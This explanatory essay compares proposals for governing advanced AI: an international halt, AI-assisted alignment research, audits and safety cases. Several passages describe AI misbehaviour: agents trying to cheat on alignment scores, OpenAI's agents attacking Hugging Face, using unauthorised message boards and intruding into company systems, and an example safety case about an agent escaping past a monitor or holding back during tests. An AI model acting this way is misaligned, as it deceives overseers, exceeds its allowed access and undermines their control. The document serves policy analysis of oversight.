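Officials can be wrong about which technology is dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption, which the US government tried to keep from criminals by restricting exports, proposing compulsory access for the authorities and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

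An international body would need its own appeals process to correct such a mistake, because a national court might have no power over it.

An oversight body can also err by approving a dangerous model, and developers might then take fewer precautions because they have its certificate. Leaving the decision to developers doesn't prevent such errors, because if ten of them judge the same risky project separately, the most optimistic one can go ahead. A single body reduces that danger, but its own mistakes can affect every developer it oversees.

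### Four positions on what to do

Supporters of a halt think that no combination of tests and supervision is good enough for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. Miotti (2026), who heads ControlAI, adds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that solving alignment would not be enough, because another company or country could still build a superintelligence without using the solution. He wants a ban soon because better algorithms and smaller chips could eventually make violations impossible to monitor.

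Leading developers want to keep building while using AI to help solve alignment. Pachocki's best argument is that past advances in alignment have come from advances in AI generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was central to the first AI assistants, and reasoning models made it possible to monitor a chain of thought. Pachocki also thinks the world will need powerful, aligned models to defend itself against dangerous ones. But Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and expects voluntary slowdowns. In June, OpenAI supported an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary.

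Others would let developers continue only under outside supervision. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lawmakers behind three US state laws, calls the summer's incidents a warning shot. METR has asked for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The case for supervision is that governments can start now, with powers they already use in other industries, and can tighten the rules as they learn. That case is weaker if capability jumps suddenly, which might leave no time to learn from a smaller accident.

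In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer ordinary regulation and resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that a ban depends on a single barrier, which one technical breakthrough could destroy, while resilience spreads defences widely. Hospitals and power companies can fix their software, and laboratories can screen orders for synthetic DNA, whatever model an attacker uses. Software for finding security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years, and defenders have benefited from it too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change was painful and that schools, hospitals and small agencies are still poorly defended.

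Their argument is most persuasive for misuse by people with limited resources. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than defending against them, and that attackers may strike before defenders are ready. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the view that people can make advanced AI safe by controlling it without aligning it. How much harm resilience can prevent therefore depends partly on whether superintelligence is possible soon. Better defences are worth having either way, and governments can build them without a treaty.

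### Can AI help solve alignment in time?

Supporters of a halt and developers agree that nobody has yet solved alignment for superintelligence, but they disagree about whether developers can solve it while they continue development, by having AI do much of the research.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the plan of using AI systems as researchers. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the hard problems quickly, and making them more capable makes them more dangerous. People would also need good grounds for believing either that the systems were trying to help, or that systems that weren't could still be made to do useful work. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

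Developers can now point to experiments such as the one in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. This imitates the problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 100% meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. The Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

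The best method also scored 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, tasks the agents had not seen. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model. Some agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without consulting the teacher.

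A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), came closer to real alignment training. Agents worked on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and breaches of privacy. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and their best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods from six human researchers. The humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run.

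Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This is good evidence that a weaker model can help align a somewhat stronger one. But a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

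These results weaken the argument that AI cannot do useful alignment research, but they provide much less evidence about tasks without a score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can check the answer, from "fuzzy" ones that need judgment. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that the next model is safe is a fuzzy task, and people may make systematic mistakes on it. Training an AI to do research that satisfies human reviewers could leave mainly the errors that those reviewers cannot see.

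Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think this could happen even if the AI researchers have no hidden goals. One danger is that many studies share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a model seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if it is safe:

| How the studies relate | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
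|---|---|---|
| All ten are independent | 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1 | About 0.1% |
| All ten depend on one shared assumption and count as a single study | 2 to 1 | About 33% |

Research mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed when AI systems do the research, because copies of a model share the same weights and training and can produce more studies than people can read. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but people might discover an error about a superintelligence only after losing control of it.

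Some evidence suggests that AI judgment is improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when a human researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, so the result does not show that Claude has better judgment than its users. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

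Developers therefore have a strong case that their safeguards can prevent known, measurable failures, but a weak case that a superintelligence would be safe, which is the claim that matters most to supporters of a halt. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to develop fully self-improving AI safely.

A halt would give researchers time, but alignment would still be hard to confirm. They could study only today's models, and methods that work on those might fail on stronger ones. Großmann also argues that alignment can't be solved once and for all, because people's values and the uses of AI keep changing. The case for a halt still holds if governments look for strong evidence about a particular next step instead of a permanent solution.

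### Combining law, audits and treaty limits

The approaches can make up for some of one another's weaknesses. Pachocki proposes turning companies' safety frameworks into standards they must meet to continue development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. The law would have to set minimum standards for what a framework contains, because a company required only to follow its own framework could comply by writing a weak one.

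Independent auditors can examine the models that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and unpublished information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. They took part voluntarily, so auditors would need a law to get the same access at less willing companies.

An audit can still miss important evidence if the company limits its scope. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studied the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, agreed with OpenAI to cover only the agents' behavior in that attack. Almost all its data came from July 7 to 13. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13, but both were outside the agreed scope. An investigator with legal powers could have examined evidence from before and after that week.

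*Safety cases.* A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, and a regulator looks for weaknesses in it. An illustrative case for an AI coding agent might contain these parts:

| Part | Example | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not cause serious harm inside the company | Does the company also plan to release it? |
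| Argument | If the agent tries to escape, a monitor will stop it | Could one weakness affect both the agent and the monitor? |
| Evidence | The monitor stopped all 1,000 simulated attacks | Who designed the attacks, and how realistic were they? |
| Assumption | The agent did not hold back during the tests | What result would show that it had? |

A monitor that stops all 1,000 attacks in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level, even if the attacks were independent and realistic. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million attempts.

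The United Kingdom made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms in 1992, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

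Regulators could guard against this by testing their own reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team hides errors in a body of AI research and another tries to find them. If the reviewers missed most of the planted errors, their approval of a real safety case would be weak evidence that the case was sound.

An international agreement could raise its compute limit only when national regulators and the treaty's oversight body both accepted a developer's safety case for a slightly larger model. Scher and colleagues suggest broader conditions for ending a halt, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

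Raising the limit in small steps would help because evidence from one model is more likely to apply to the next if the two are similar. Regulators could also lower the limit again after a serious incident. Developers would write most of the safety cases and profit from their approval, so reviewers would need enough staff and computing power to repeat the important tests themselves. If reviewers could not tell whether a safety case was sound, they would leave the limit unchanged.
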